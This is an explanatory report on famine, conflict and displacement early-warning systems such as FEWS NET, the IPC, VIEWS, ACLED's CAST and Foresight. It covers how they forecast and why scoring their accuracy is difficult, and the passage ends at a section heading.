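# Acting on AI forecasts of catastrophe: lessons from famine, conflict and displacement early warning

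## What the warning systems predict and how they do it

Humanitarian early warning means forecasting famine, war and mass displacement early enough for governments and aid agencies to prepare. Famine forecasts began in the 1980s. Forecasts of war and displacement followed, and many of these now come from machine-learning models, which learn statistical patterns from past data. Some warnings were wrong, and some correct ones changed nothing. That record is useful to anyone who has to decide how to respond to an AI model's forecast of catastrophe.

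An AI forecast is one made by a machine-learning model or a large language model (the kind behind chatbots), whether or not a person reviews it. By this definition, the conflict and displacement systems make AI forecasts, but the two main famine systems do not, because people weigh the evidence and decide on the answer.

### Famine

The US government launched the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 in response to the famine in Ethiopia, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, paid for it. Its analysts follow drought, crop production, food prices and other indicators in more than 30 countries, according to Kent, in *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*. (Kent was writing in 2025, when cuts to US aid had taken the system offline; it has since reopened.)

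FEWS NET reports its findings on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Fifteen organisations, including UN agencies, Oxfam and Save the Children, maintain the scale. National working groups, hosted by the government where feasible, also use it for their own assessments, which are also called "the IPC". FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes each phase by how households are coping, and USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) adds the rate of acute malnutrition that analysts expect in an area at each phase from 2 upwards.

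| Phase | How households are coping | Acute malnutrition in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | They meet essential needs without unusual measures | – |
| 2 Stressed | They eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–10% |
| 3 Crisis | They have gaps in their food, or avoid gaps only by using up what they live from | 10–15% |
| 4 Emergency | They have large gaps, or avoid them only by emergency measures | 15–30% |
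| 5 Famine | They have an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 30% or more |

An area is classified by the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) gives a made-up example in which 20 percent of people are in Phase 1, 25 percent in Phase 2, 30 percent in Phase 3, 20 percent in Phase 4 and 5 percent in Phase 5. Phases 4 and 5 together include 25 percent of people, so the map shows the area in Phase 4 and does not show the 5 percent who are already starving.

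Famine has a stricter test. An area is in famine when all of these hold at once:

- at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, which in practice means a weight far too low for their height;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from hunger and disease together.

IPC (2025) gives the same figures in its fact sheet on famine. In a district of 100,000 people the third threshold means 20 deaths a day, or 1,800 over the 90 days that a mortality survey often covers. Deaths from wounds do not count towards it. Analysts with clear evidence for only two of the thresholds can still classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" if other signs suggest that the area has probably crossed the third.

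Hunger comes before malnutrition, and malnutrition before most deaths, so an area can have many starving households and still not be in famine. The IPC classifies such households as "Catastrophe" and uses "Famine" only for areas, though both are Phase 5. A famine forecast therefore predicts the last stage of a long decline. Under IPC guidance, a response that begins after famine has arrived is late, because many people will already have died, and the guidance calls for urgent action at Phase 4.

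To look ahead, analysts build what they call a most likely scenario. As FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* sets out, they go through the same eight steps every four months:

1. Fix the area and the period, usually the coming eight months.
2. Classify the present situation.
3. Write down assumptions about the future, such as rainfall, prices and fighting.
4. Work out what those assumptions do to the income of poor households.
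5. Work out what they do to the households' sources of food.
6. Assign the households a phase.
7. Assign the area a phase.
8. List events that could change the result.

The IPC follows much the same sequence, and the manual includes an example of the reasoning. In the example, poor households normally get about 55 percent of the food they need in a year from maize they grow themselves. Several climate centres forecast weak rains from October to December. The harvest will then be poor and farm work scarce, and no other harvest comes between February and May. Households will run out of stored food and have to buy more with less money than usual, so their situation will get worse.

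An outsider can follow this reasoning and dispute any step in it, which is an advantage over most statistical models. But even the most likely scenario can easily have less than a 50 percent chance of being right, because it depends on several assumptions all being right. If there are four independent assumptions and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 41 percent.

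FEWS NET's *Scenario Development for Food Security Early Warning* (2018) justifies the method by arguing that the causes of hunger are too complex for anyone to predict outcomes definitively. The same reasoning supports publishing less likely outcomes, which FEWS NET does for the worst of them. Under its *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2023), analysts grade the likelihood of an alternative scenario that ends in famine as very low, low, moderate, high or very high. At "moderate" they announce a risk of famine, and at "high" the scenario becomes the most likely one. None of the five grades has a numerical probability. The IPC allows analysts to describe better or worse scenarios in text, but its maps and population figures show only the most likely one.

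Both systems also include food aid in their projections if agencies have planned it and will probably fund and deliver it, but not if they have only requested it. So a district can stay in Phase 3 on the map because analysts expect aid that later doesn't arrive. FEWS NET publishes a second set of maps with an exclamation mark on areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid.

The IPC and FEWS NET use the same scale and similar methods, but their projections still differ. An IPC assessment needs consensus among governments, UN agencies and charities, whereas FEWS NET reaches its own conclusions. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that, between 2017 and 2025, FEWS NET projected Phases 4 and 5 in Somalia considerably more often than the IPC did. A funding rule tuned to one system would therefore release money at different times if it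 used the other's projections.

### Conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts how many people will die in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run it. Each month it issues a forecast for each of the next 36 months, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*. It makes these forecasts for every country and, within Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 km on a side.

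*ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version, which covered only Africa but also forecast fighting between non-state groups and attacks on civilians. It combined the forecasts of a set of models, called an ensemble. Each model represented one theme in conflict research or one statistical technique. According to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, a later version learned from more than 30 years of data on more than 250 variables. These include past violence, climate, geography, political institutions and the economy.

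The model's central estimates for 2026 included 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan (PRIO, 2025). The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled in a month but was still well below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025. PRIO acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

Part of the reason may lie in how the model learns. In a talk on VIEWS its director, Håvard Hegre, explained that training minimises the squared error on ln(Y + 1), where Y is the number of deaths. The logarithm keeps a few enormous wars from dominating everything else. On this scale, forecasting no deaths when one person dies is about as bad as forecasting 1,000 when 2,000 die. It also does something odd to rare disasters. Take a country with a 90 percent chance of no deaths and a 10 percent chance of 1,000. The average outcome is 100 deaths. A model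 that fits the logarithm perfectly, and then converts back without a correction, will forecast one. (Hegre's own slide lists the benefits of the logarithm and then asks "Or is it?")

Someone worried about the 1,000 deaths needs the probability that deaths will pass a set level, which VIEWS also supplies. A version for the UN's commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) maps the chance of at least 25 deaths in a country in a given month, as ESCWA's *Predicted Probability of State-based Deadly Violence* describes. During 2025 the VIEWS team rebuilt its software, partly to support models of uncertainty and forecasts of how many people will need aid. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) lists the British, German and Canadian governments as users and reports that the team rarely learns what they do with the forecasts.

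ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, publishes the Conflict Alert System (CAST) every week. CAST forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods, by province and by country. It counts a battle with no deaths the same as a massacre, whereas VIEWS forecasts deaths, so the two systems can rank two countries differently even if both are right.

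ACLED's *CAST methodology* lists the model's inputs as recent violence in the province and its neighbours, the kinds of armed group active, peace agreements, population, infant mortality and political institutions. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. ACLED then adjusts the provincial forecasts so that they add up to the national one. To get a range around each forecast, ACLED reruns the model on past periods, collects its errors in each place, and sets the high and low bounds wide enough to have covered a chosen share of them, such as 95 percent.

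Conflict Forecast, the third system, bases its forecasts on more than five million news articles, as Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) describe in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*. An algorithm sorts the articles' vocabulary into 15 topics, with no information about which topics might signal war. The system then calculates each topic's share of the news for each country and month. The weight of older news falls by a fifth every month, so it is about half after three months. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, uses these shares and the country's history of violence to make the forecast.

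The system estimates two probabilities, each for the next 3 months and the next 12. The first is the chance of any violence, meaning at least one death. The second is the chance of armed conflict, which Mueller and colleagues set at 0.5 deaths a month per million inhabitants, or 20 deaths a month in a country of 40 million. A separate model estimates deaths per head for countries already at war. The system does not predict invasions of one country by another.

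Mueller and colleagues built their system around what they call the hard problem of conflict prediction, which is to forecast onset, the start of violence in a place that has been at peace. Countries that have just had a war often have another, so a model can do well by predicting war wherever there was one last year. But prevention has most to gain from forecasts of onset, and the history of violence helps little with those. Mueller and colleagues argue that news text adds most in places that have been at peace.

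### Displacement

The Danish Refugee Council has used a system named Foresight since 2020 to forecast how many people each country's crises will have displaced. Its forecasts extend up to three years beyond the current year and cover more than 25 countries, home to around 89 percent of the world's displaced people. Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, trace its design to interviews with thousands of people on the move. The team drew up a list of causes from these people's reasons for leaving and matched the causes to more than 120 national indicators in areas such as conflict, food, work, education and governance.

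The system uses a separate set of decision trees to forecast each year ahead. Many of the indicators are published with long delays, so the system first extrapolates them to the present. It then forecasts a national total with a range around it. Staff can also estimate what would happen if, say, conflict rose by 5 percent, but they use a simpler model for this because the main one gave unstable results.

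The International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN agency that counts displaced people in the field through its Displacement Tracking Matrix, has its own forecasting models.

### What each kind of answer allows a user to check

| System | What it forecasts | How far ahead | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET | IPC phase of each area | up to 8 months | One scenario, sometimes with a risk of famine in words |
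| IPC | Phase of each area, people in each phase | a few weeks to a year | One scenario |
| VIEWS | Deaths in state-based conflict | 1–36 months | A single number, plus probabilities of passing set levels |
| CAST | Violent events | six four-week periods | A single number with a range |
| Conflict Forecast | Any violence, armed conflict, deaths per head | 3 and 12 months | Probabilities for the first two, a single number for the third |
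| Foresight | Displaced people in each country | current year and the next three | A single number with a range |

The last column matters because only stated probabilities can be tested for calibration, which is how closely they match the frequency of the events. If a model gives a 20 percent chance of violence in each of 100 cases, violence should follow in about 20 of them. A single predicted number can't be tested this way. Suppose VIEWS had forecast 4,300 deaths in Sudan for a year in which 6,000 people died. The forecast was too low, but the number alone doesn't show how likely a toll of 6,000 was.

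A range is a partial exception because it comes with a probability. A 95 percent range should contain about 95 of every 100 outcomes. Foresight's ranges should contain half of all outcomes, but Nair and colleagues report that they had too little data to check this. FEWS NET describes risks in words. Counting how often famine follows a "moderate" risk would be useful, but FEWS NET states no figure to compare the count with.

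Any warning system can also be measured by its lead time, the time between a warning and the event it warns of. In June, FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) named the countries where FEWS NET expected the greatest need for food aid in December, a lead time of about six months. An IPC report on Kenya that the Food Security Portal lists under 14 September 2026 makes a projection for November to January, a period that began seven weeks later.

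In a hypothetical group of 1,000 peaceful districts, violence breaks out in 50 within a year. The base rate, the share of possible cases in which the event happens, is 5 percent. A system warns of violence in 80 districts and is right about 40. Its precision, the share of warnings that the event follows, is 50 percent. Its recall, the share of events that a warning preceded, is 80 percent, because it warned of 40 of the 50 outbreaks. A forecaster who never warned anyone would be right about 950 of the 1,000 districts but have a recall of zero, so "percent correct" means very little when events are this rare. Real base rates can be far lower. In the conflict data that Hegre described, 99.5 percent of the observations are zeros.

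The simplest benchmark for a warning system is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the next period will be like the last one. If a country has two million displaced people this year, the forecast for next year is also two million. This requires no model, and in long crises such as Afghanistan's it is hard to improve on. A system's skill score is the percentage by which it makes fewer errors than the no-change forecast. If the no-change forecast gets 40 districts wrong and the system gets 30 wrong, the system's skill score is 25 percent.

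## Settle how the outcome will be known

Precision, recall and skill scores compare a forecast with what happened, so someone first has to establish what happened. Evaluators rely on outcome data such as IPC assessments or counts of battle deaths, which are also estimates, often made by people who could not reach the place. A correct forecast can therefore score badly, or a wrong one score well. This can happen when the forecaster also keeps the record, when the record is biased or has gaps in the worst-affected places, or when the forecast changes what happens.

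### When the forecaster also keeps the record

Evaluators usually test FEWS NET's projections against FEWS NET's own later assessments. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) does this for 24 African countries and Yemen. For each area, it compares the projected phase with the phase FEWS NET reported in its next outlook, about four months later. The two agreed 78 percent of the time. The paper calls the later report "ground truth", as is common in this field.

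The evaluators were independent of FEWS NET, but the outcome data came from FEWS NET's own later assessments. Suppose analysts in one country depend on reports from market towns and don't see that herders further out have run out of food. In February they project Phase 2 for the herders' district, and in June, using the same kind of reports, they assess it as Phase 2. The projection counts as correct, although the district may be in Phase 4. A later assessment will usually reveal a surprise, such as a flood or a new war, but it can't reveal a mistake the analysts made both times. So the 78 percent shows how well FEWS NET predicts its own later assessments. That is useful to a donor whose budget follows those assessments, but it is weaker evidence of how well FEWS NET predicts hunger.

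Conflict forecasters have a milder form of the problem. ACLED tests its forecasting system, CAST, on events that it recorded itself. VIEWS predicts the death counts of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which belongs to one of the two institutions that run VIEWS. Outsiders can at least check individual events, since ACLED lists the date, place and sources of each.

Violence that never entered the data is hard to check for. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, explain that forecasters use the same event data twice, as a record of past violence, which is often the most important input, and as the outcome to be predicted. Most of the data come from news reports. These tend to be accurate enough about the events they cover, but it is often hard to tell what share of the violence they miss. That share depends on what editors find newsworthy and on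 whether information can get out. If reporters never reach a valley, a model may learn that the valley is peaceful, forecast peace and be scored as correct even if there was violence.

One remedy is a second record that someone else keeps. For hunger, this could be a household survey of what people eat. The Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* reports that IPC analysts can rarely use such surveys, because they are slow and expensive and war often prevents them. Analysts rely heavily on substitutes, such as how varied a household's diet is. Researchers the IPC hired to check its accuracy concluded that no true measure existed to check it against, so they tested whether its figures agreed with the evidence available to the analysts.

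### When the count is biased

Those researchers, Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim, examined nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. They also held about 20 interviews with agencies that use the IPC. These users tended to assume that it exaggerates food insecurity, but the data indicated an underestimate.

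In one test, the team found that areas bunched just below the 20 percent threshold for Phase 3, in several countries with different overall levels of hunger. If analysts were simply measuring hunger, the number of areas just below the threshold should be close to the number just above. The undercounting also seemed to be worse where the indicators were noisier. Baylis thinks the committees choose a low figure when in doubt because they worry about being accused of exaggeration.

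To see how many people this might leave out, the team estimated from the available data that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The IPC's figure was 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is more than a fifth of the team's estimate.

The bunching is the stronger of these two results, because local knowledge can hardly explain why so many areas fall just below the threshold. The 66.2 million depends on the benchmark. *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, the team's longer report to the IPC, uses the average of the food security indicators as one benchmark. A committee may have good local reasons to discount one of those indicators, which could explain a lower total.

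Baylis's research group, EDGE Lab (2024), reproduced the IPC website's more cautious summary of the commissioned report. The summary describes the phase classifications as highly consistent with the IPC's own manual, and the population counts as low only "relative to our reference points". It also reports that the IPC's projections were not consistently higher or lower than its later assessments. If the assessments are too low, the projections are probably too low by a similar amount, and testing the projections against the assessments will not reveal the error.

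A more accurate model could even score worse. Suppose 22 percent of people in a district are in crisis, and the model correctly forecasts Phase 3. If the committee settles on 19 percent, just below the 20 percent threshold for Phase 3, the forecast is counted as a false alarm. Apparent changes over time are also suspect. *Inside the black box*, another study of IPC assessments, found some evidence that working groups weigh indicators differently from one time to another in the same location, which could change a district's phase even when hunger there has not changed.

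Famine poses a further difficulty because its definition includes a death rate. In the Dutch Hunger Winter of 1944–45, infant mortality in major cities reached four times its pre-war level, and mortality among children aged one to four rose sevenfold. Lumey, who has studied the episode extensively, points out in Columbia University's *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* that these increases would not meet the IPC's current famine threshold for children under five. A forecast of "famine" in the IPC's sense might therefore have been scored as a false alarm, even though mass starvation occurred.

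Counts of war deaths can disagree far more than counts of hungry people. The table compares two sets of figures for 2022. The first set comes from PRIO. It is consistent with UCDP's total of at least 180,000 battle deaths for the two wars together, reported in Uppsala University's *Number of deaths in armed conflicts has doubled* (2023). The second set is ACLED's, as it stood in early 2023, and comes from ACCORD's *Ethiopia, Year 2022* (2023) and Davis's *Table of armed conflicts active in 2022*.

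| Deaths in 2022 | PRIO, in line with UCDP (battle deaths) | ACLED (all political violence) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | more than 100,000, in the Tigray war alone | 6,797 |
| Ukraine | more than 81,000 | 28,357 |

A forecast of 10,000 deaths for Ethiopia would have been almost 50 percent too high by ACLED's count and at least 90 percent too low by UCDP's.

Definitions can't explain the Ethiopian gap. ACLED counts deaths in riots and attacks on civilians as well as in battles, so with equal information its total should be the larger one. But ACLED works mostly from published reports and uses the most conservative estimate available. According to ACCORD, if a report mentions "hundreds" of dead, ACLED enters 100. This produces low totals when few journalists can observe a war, and UCDP says the Ethiopian war took place in the "media's blind spot". Davis warns that ACLED's figures for both countries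 may be severe underestimates, and UCDP calls its own figure low too.

The category of death matters as much as the dataset. In 2025 a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher, and reports of extensive massacres followed. UCDP classes attacks on civilians as "one-sided violence" and counts the deaths separately from battle deaths. Its worldwide count of deaths from one-sided violence rose to about 76,500 in 2025, more than five times the 2024 figure, largely because of El Fasher, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). A forecast of deaths in state-based conflict could therefore be exactly right about Sudan and still exclude the killings reported in El Fasher.

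Even "ACLED's total for Sudan" is ambiguous. The UK government's *Sudan* (2026) gives it as 52,904 deaths as of June 2026, while PBS's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1000 civilians in Sudan this year* gives at least 59,000 for three years of war. ACLED also revises its figures when better information arrives. Estimates from all sources range from 20,000 to 150,000.

The two sides must agree on a written scoring rule before the forecast is made, because afterwards each can pick the count that suits it. The rule should name the dataset, the category of death, the area and the date on which the evaluator will download the data. Scoring against two datasets helps. If one model beats another on both, the ranking probably holds, but if it wins on only one, the result may come from how the deaths were counted.

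### When the data disappear

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government paused foreign aid. It resumed reporting in early May, but its first publication, the *Global Food Security Update* (2025), gave neither phases for areas within countries nor new estimates of the number of people in need. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (August 2026) counts the interruption as lasting through June. The interruption affected two of the year's three regular assessment rounds, so the assessments that would have tested projections from late 2024 were missing.

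The World Bank describes losses elsewhere as well:

- The 2026 edition of the Global Report on Food Crises, which compiles IPC assessments, selected 65 countries and territories and found no usable data for 18 of them.
- The World Food Programme interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024.
- The UN refugee agency and the IOM, whose counts help to show whether a displacement forecast was right, had cut their data staff by about 40 percent by early 2026.
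- In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect fresh data for the assessment round of March 2026.

The Bank estimates that the countries without usable data had 44 million people living in crisis-affected areas, out of 335 million in all 65. (It also puts the share outside monitoring at nearly one in three, but 44 million out of 335 million is 13 percent.)

The Global Report attributes these gaps partly to lack of money and partly to restrictions on collecting or sharing data. *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, Reuters, 2024) reports that governments and rebels obstruct the IPC to avoid famine declarations. Data are therefore likely to be missing where conditions are worst, so an evaluator who scores only the places with data may leave out the hardest cases.

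Missing countries also distort totals. The Global Report counted more than 295 million people in acute hunger in 53 countries for 2024 (DevelopmentAid, *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition rise for sixth consecutive year*) and 266 million in 47 countries for 2025 (UNHCR, *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*). The total fell even though the hungry share of the population analysed rose slightly, from 22.6 to almost 23 percent. These figures imply that the population analysed shrank from about 1.3 billion to under 1.2 billion. A forecaster who had predicted no change would have been nearly right about the share but about 29 million too high on the total.

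When some outcomes are unknown, an evaluator can report a range. Suppose a system warned that 20 districts would reach Phase 4, and analysts later assessed 12 of them and found nine in Phase 4. Precision is 75 percent if the evaluator ignores the other eight districts. Counting them, it is between 45 percent (nine out of 20), if none reached Phase 4, and 85 percent (17 out of 20), if all did. If evidence showed that a government kept assessors out of the eight districts because people there were hungry, the evaluator would have reason to lean towards the upper figure.

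Filling the gaps with another model's estimates is riskier. The World Bank does this for food prices where official inflation data are missing. This is reasonable for planning but a poor way to grade a forecast, because two models trained on similar data may agree even when both are wrong. An evaluator also cannot simply switch from FEWS NET to the IPC halfway through, because the two can place the same area in different phases.

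### When the forecast changes what happens

Michelson describes the trouble with assessments that help avert hunger: "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." Agencies issue famine warnings to bring in aid, and if the aid works, the famine doesn't happen.

Suppose a system warns that 100 districts will reach Phase 4, and 80 of them would in fact do so without help. Agencies send food to all 100, which keeps 40 of the 80 out of Phase 4. An evaluator then finds 40 districts in Phase 4 and calculates a precision of 40 percent, although the warning was right about 80 districts. The evaluator has counted the 40 districts that the aid saved as false alarms, along with the 20 real ones. If the food had saved 70 districts, the apparent precision would have been only 10 percent, because a more effective response makes the warning look less accurate.

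These records cause further harm if they are used to retrain a model. For 60 districts, they list failed rains and rising prices but no severe outcome. Unless aid is among the model's inputs, retraining will make it underestimate the danger of such signs. It will give lower probabilities in the next drought, and agencies that rely on it may send too little aid.

Somalia is a current example of this problem. The World Bank reports that in February 2026 monitoring data supported the first activation of the country's National Preparedness Plan, which mobilised $50 million from one of the Bank's funds for an early response. Agencies are trying to protect 1.8 million children at risk of acute malnutrition. Each child they protect lowers the count of malnourished children, which might otherwise have confirmed the danger.

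In other cases aid changes the outcome, but it is unclear whether the warning brought the aid. The IPC announced a famine in Gaza Governorate on 22 August 2025. FDD's *Global Hunger Monitor Confirms No Famine in Gaza* (2025) reports that a ceasefire began on 10 October, more aid arrived, and the IPC found no famine on 19 December. The IRC (2025), an aid agency, linked the improvement to food becoming more available. By July 2026 the IPC classified the entire Gaza Strip in Phase 3 and credited aid for the gains, in a report listed by the Food Security Portal. An August forecast that the famine would last until December would count as wrong. The case is good evidence that food can end a famine. But the ceasefire improved access and may have had causes other than the famine announcement, so the case is only weak evidence that the announcement helped end the famine.

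A conflict forecast can help cause the unrest it predicts or help prevent it. Suppose a government receives a forecast of unrest in one province and sends troops. If the soldiers fire on a demonstration, the forecast comes true partly because the government acted on it. If fear of the soldiers keeps people at home, the forecast looks like a false alarm, even though unrest may have been about to break out. The VIEWS team rarely learns what governments do with its forecasts, so it would struggle to tell such cases from ordinary correct forecasts and false alarms.

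No evaluator can observe what would have happened without the forecast, so a forecaster can explain away any false alarm by claiming that the warning led to aid that prevented the crisis. A log of who received the forecast and what they did, where and when, lets the evaluator check whether enough aid arrived in time for that to be plausible. For example, two weeks of food for 10,000 people can't have kept a district of 200,000 out of Phase 4.

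The evaluator can also score the steps that aid doesn't affect. In the IPC manual's maize example, food aid can keep a poor harvest from causing hunger, but it has no effect on the rain. If the rains and the harvest failed as forecast, and hunger stayed low where food arrived, the aid plausibly prevented a crisis. If the rains were good, the warning was probably based on a mistake.

To estimate how many crises aid prevented, the evaluator needs some districts that received a warning but no aid. Suppose 100 districts received warnings, and aid reached 60 of them before the money ran out. Thirty of the 40 districts without aid reached Phase 4, as did 21 of the 60 with aid, so the warnings' apparent precision is 51 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 75 percent of the aided districts, or 45, would have reached Phase 4 without help. In that case, aid prevented 24 crises, and the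 warnings' precision without it would have been 75 percent. But the groups are seldom alike. The 75 percent estimate for the aided districts is too low if agencies went to the worst places first, and may be too high if fighting kept them out of the other 40.

A fixed rule for releasing money allows a fairer comparison. If districts receive aid only when a forecast puts at least 20 percent of their people in crisis, those at 19 percent and those at 21 percent should be nearly alike except for the aid. The comparison works only if nobody adjusts the figures near the threshold, but the bunching that Lentz and her colleagues found suggests that IPC committees do.

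A simpler option for a new model is to run it for a year or two and seal its forecasts until the outcomes are known. Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so it can't change the outcome. Other warnings will still bring aid during the trial, though. The evaluators would also need to decide beforehand what to do if the model forecasts a famine that nobody else expects.

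## Test a famine forecast against a forecast of no change

Most districts are in the same IPC phase in June as they were in February. A forecast of no change will therefore usually be right, and a famine forecast is worth producing only if it does better. Several studies have compared FEWS NET's projections with its later assessments, so any errors in those assessments also affect the studies' results. Researchers have also built machine-learning models as alternatives to the analysts' projections, but some of the best-known scores for these models were reported without a no-change forecast's score for comparison.

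### FEWS NET's record

*How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) examined projections for Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. Accuracy was high overall but lower in the northeast, where hunger is common and information is probably scarce. It also fell during the El Niño of 2015–16, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that affected rainfall differently across Ethiopia. Results were mixed for places moving from food security into crisis, the cases a donor most needs to know about. Accuracy did not improve over the period.

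Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020), in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*, extended the test to the Greater Horn of Africa and looked for the causes of the errors. Uncertainty about the weather mattered twice as much as conflict. The worst projections came in seasons like that El Niño and in places with internal wars, such as South Sudan. Analysts tended to predict moves into crisis better where such moves were frequent, possibly because they understood the causes better there.

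Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, covered 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. They divided the map into half-degree squares and compared each square's medium-term projection with a later assessment. The two agreed 84 percent of the time, but agreement dropped sharply as hunger became more severe. When they differed, the projected phase was more often too high than too low.

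*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, the 2024 study behind the 78 percent figure, used reports from 2016 onwards. Instead of grid squares, it used small areas where people share both a local government and a way of making a living, such as fishing or herding. A large stretch of rangeland fills many squares but may be only one such area, and every area counts equally, however many people live there. Because the units, years and projections all differ, the fall from 84 to 78 percent doesn't show that FEWS NET got worse, though the study did find a decline of about 3 percent between 2017–2019 and the years from 2020.

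The study also scored three simple rules on the same areas:

| Forecast for the next assessment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Same phase as in the last assessment (no change) | 76% |
| The worse of the last two phases | 74% |
| Same phase as a year earlier | 67% |

Out of 100 areas, the no-change forecast gets 24 wrong and FEWS NET gets 22 wrong. FEWS NET's skill score is therefore

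(0.78 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percent.

Even this skill score is imprecise, because both accuracies are rounded. It could be from 4 percent (if the accuracies were 77.5 and 76.5 percent) to 12 percent (if they were 78.5 and 75.5 percent).

FEWS NET's projections were about 92 percent accurate in Uganda and Cameroon, 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. These differences mostly reflect how often the phase changes. Uganda has enough food most of the time, so a projection of Phase 1 is usually right, and a copy of the last map would be too. FEWS NET's projections could even improve on copying the most in Somalia. If copying were right only 45 percent of the time there, an accuracy of 57 percent would mean a skill score of 22 percent.

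The study attributes some of the worst results to specific unexpected events. In Somalia in the second half of 2019, rain far above average followed a long drought. The forecasts got the rainfall badly wrong, and flash floods displaced more people than analysts expected. In South Sudan, most of the errors came from fighting, which breaks out too quickly for analysts to include it in their assumptions.

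The largest drop came in projections made in the summer of 2020 for that autumn. Analysts overestimated how much Covid-19 would increase hunger, and expected Phase 4 in parts of Yemen and Sudan that did not reach it. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, criticises early warning systems for the opposite error in East Africa, where forecasts made just before the pandemic were much too low. Both accounts can be right, because the earlier forecasts did not include a pandemic, and analysts making the later ones had no comparable event from which to estimate its effects.

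### What an accuracy of 78 percent can hide

Suppose that 76 of 100 districts stay in the same phase, 12 get worse and 12 improve. Two forecasters get these numbers right:

| Districts | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 76 that stay the same | 76 | 69 |
| 12 that get worse | 0 | 9 |
| 12 that improve | 2 | 0 |
| **Total right** | **78** | **78** |

Forecasters A and B have the same accuracy and the same skill score of 8 percent. But A never warns of a deterioration, while B catches nine of the 12 deteriorations and raises seven false alarms in districts where nothing changed. An aid agency should pay for B's forecasts and ignore A's, but it can't learn this from their accuracy.

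FEWS NET seems closer to B. *Predicting food crises using news streams* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger, 2023) scored FEWS NET's analysts on outbreaks, in which a district rises to Phase 3 or worse and stays there for at least two assessments. The analysts had a recall of 51 percent and a precision of 71 percent. A no-change forecast has a recall of zero on this test, because it never predicts that a district will enter a crisis. Predicting half of all outbreaks is much more useful to a donor than a skill score of 8 percent suggests.

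These figures mostly reflect FEWS NET's warnings of Phase 3, because only 48 of the 1,852 outbreaks in the test periods reached Phase 4 or 5. For those phases, the best evidence is still Backer and Billing's finding that accuracy dropped sharply.

FEWS NET's best-known success also shows that an average can hide a forecast's value when hunger is worsening. FEWS NET says it used patterns in sea temperatures to forecast all five consecutive droughts that struck the eastern Horn of Africa from 2020. The warnings helped to bring more than $1.8 billion in US aid. Someone who expected each rainy season to resemble the last would have been right about four of the five droughts. But someone who reused the previous map of IPC phases each time would have missed the hunger that built up as one harvest after another failed.

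### Checking for bias without probabilities

FEWS NET projects phases without probabilities, but an evaluator can still check for bias by comparing the number of areas projected in each phase with the number later assessed in that phase. If FEWS NET projects Phase 4 in 100 areas and later finds only 70 areas in Phase 4, its projections were too severe overall. If it finds 100 areas in Phase 4, its projections were not too severe overall, even if 40 of those areas were not among the ones it projected.

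A wrong projection of Phase 4 is nearly always too high, because famine (Phase 5) is so rare, while a wrong projection of Phase 1 is always too low. Even an unbiased forecaster will therefore appear to exaggerate if we look only at areas with severe projections. This may explain part of the over-projection that Backer and Billing found. They also connect the pattern with differences in humanitarian response, which is consistent with aid making correct warnings look wrong.

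A donor can also use the record to estimate the missing probabilities. If FEWS NET has projected Phase 4 in 200 areas and 110 of them reached it, the next such projection has about a 55 percent chance of coming true. Ideally the estimate would use data from the same country, given how much Somalia differs from Cameroon, but that leaves fewer cases.

A newer system, *CERES* (Pedersen, 2026), publishes probabilities from the start. Each week it estimates the chance that each of 43 countries will have conditions of Phase 3 or worse, Phase 4 or worse, and Phase 5, 90 days ahead. Pedersen promises to score every forecast in public. Although the C in CERES stands for "calibrated", Pedersen describes calibration as a goal that the system has yet to demonstrate. CERES gave its Tier 1 rating to all four past emergencies in a check, but the check could not have revealed a false alarm because it included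 only real crises.

### Machine-learning rivals

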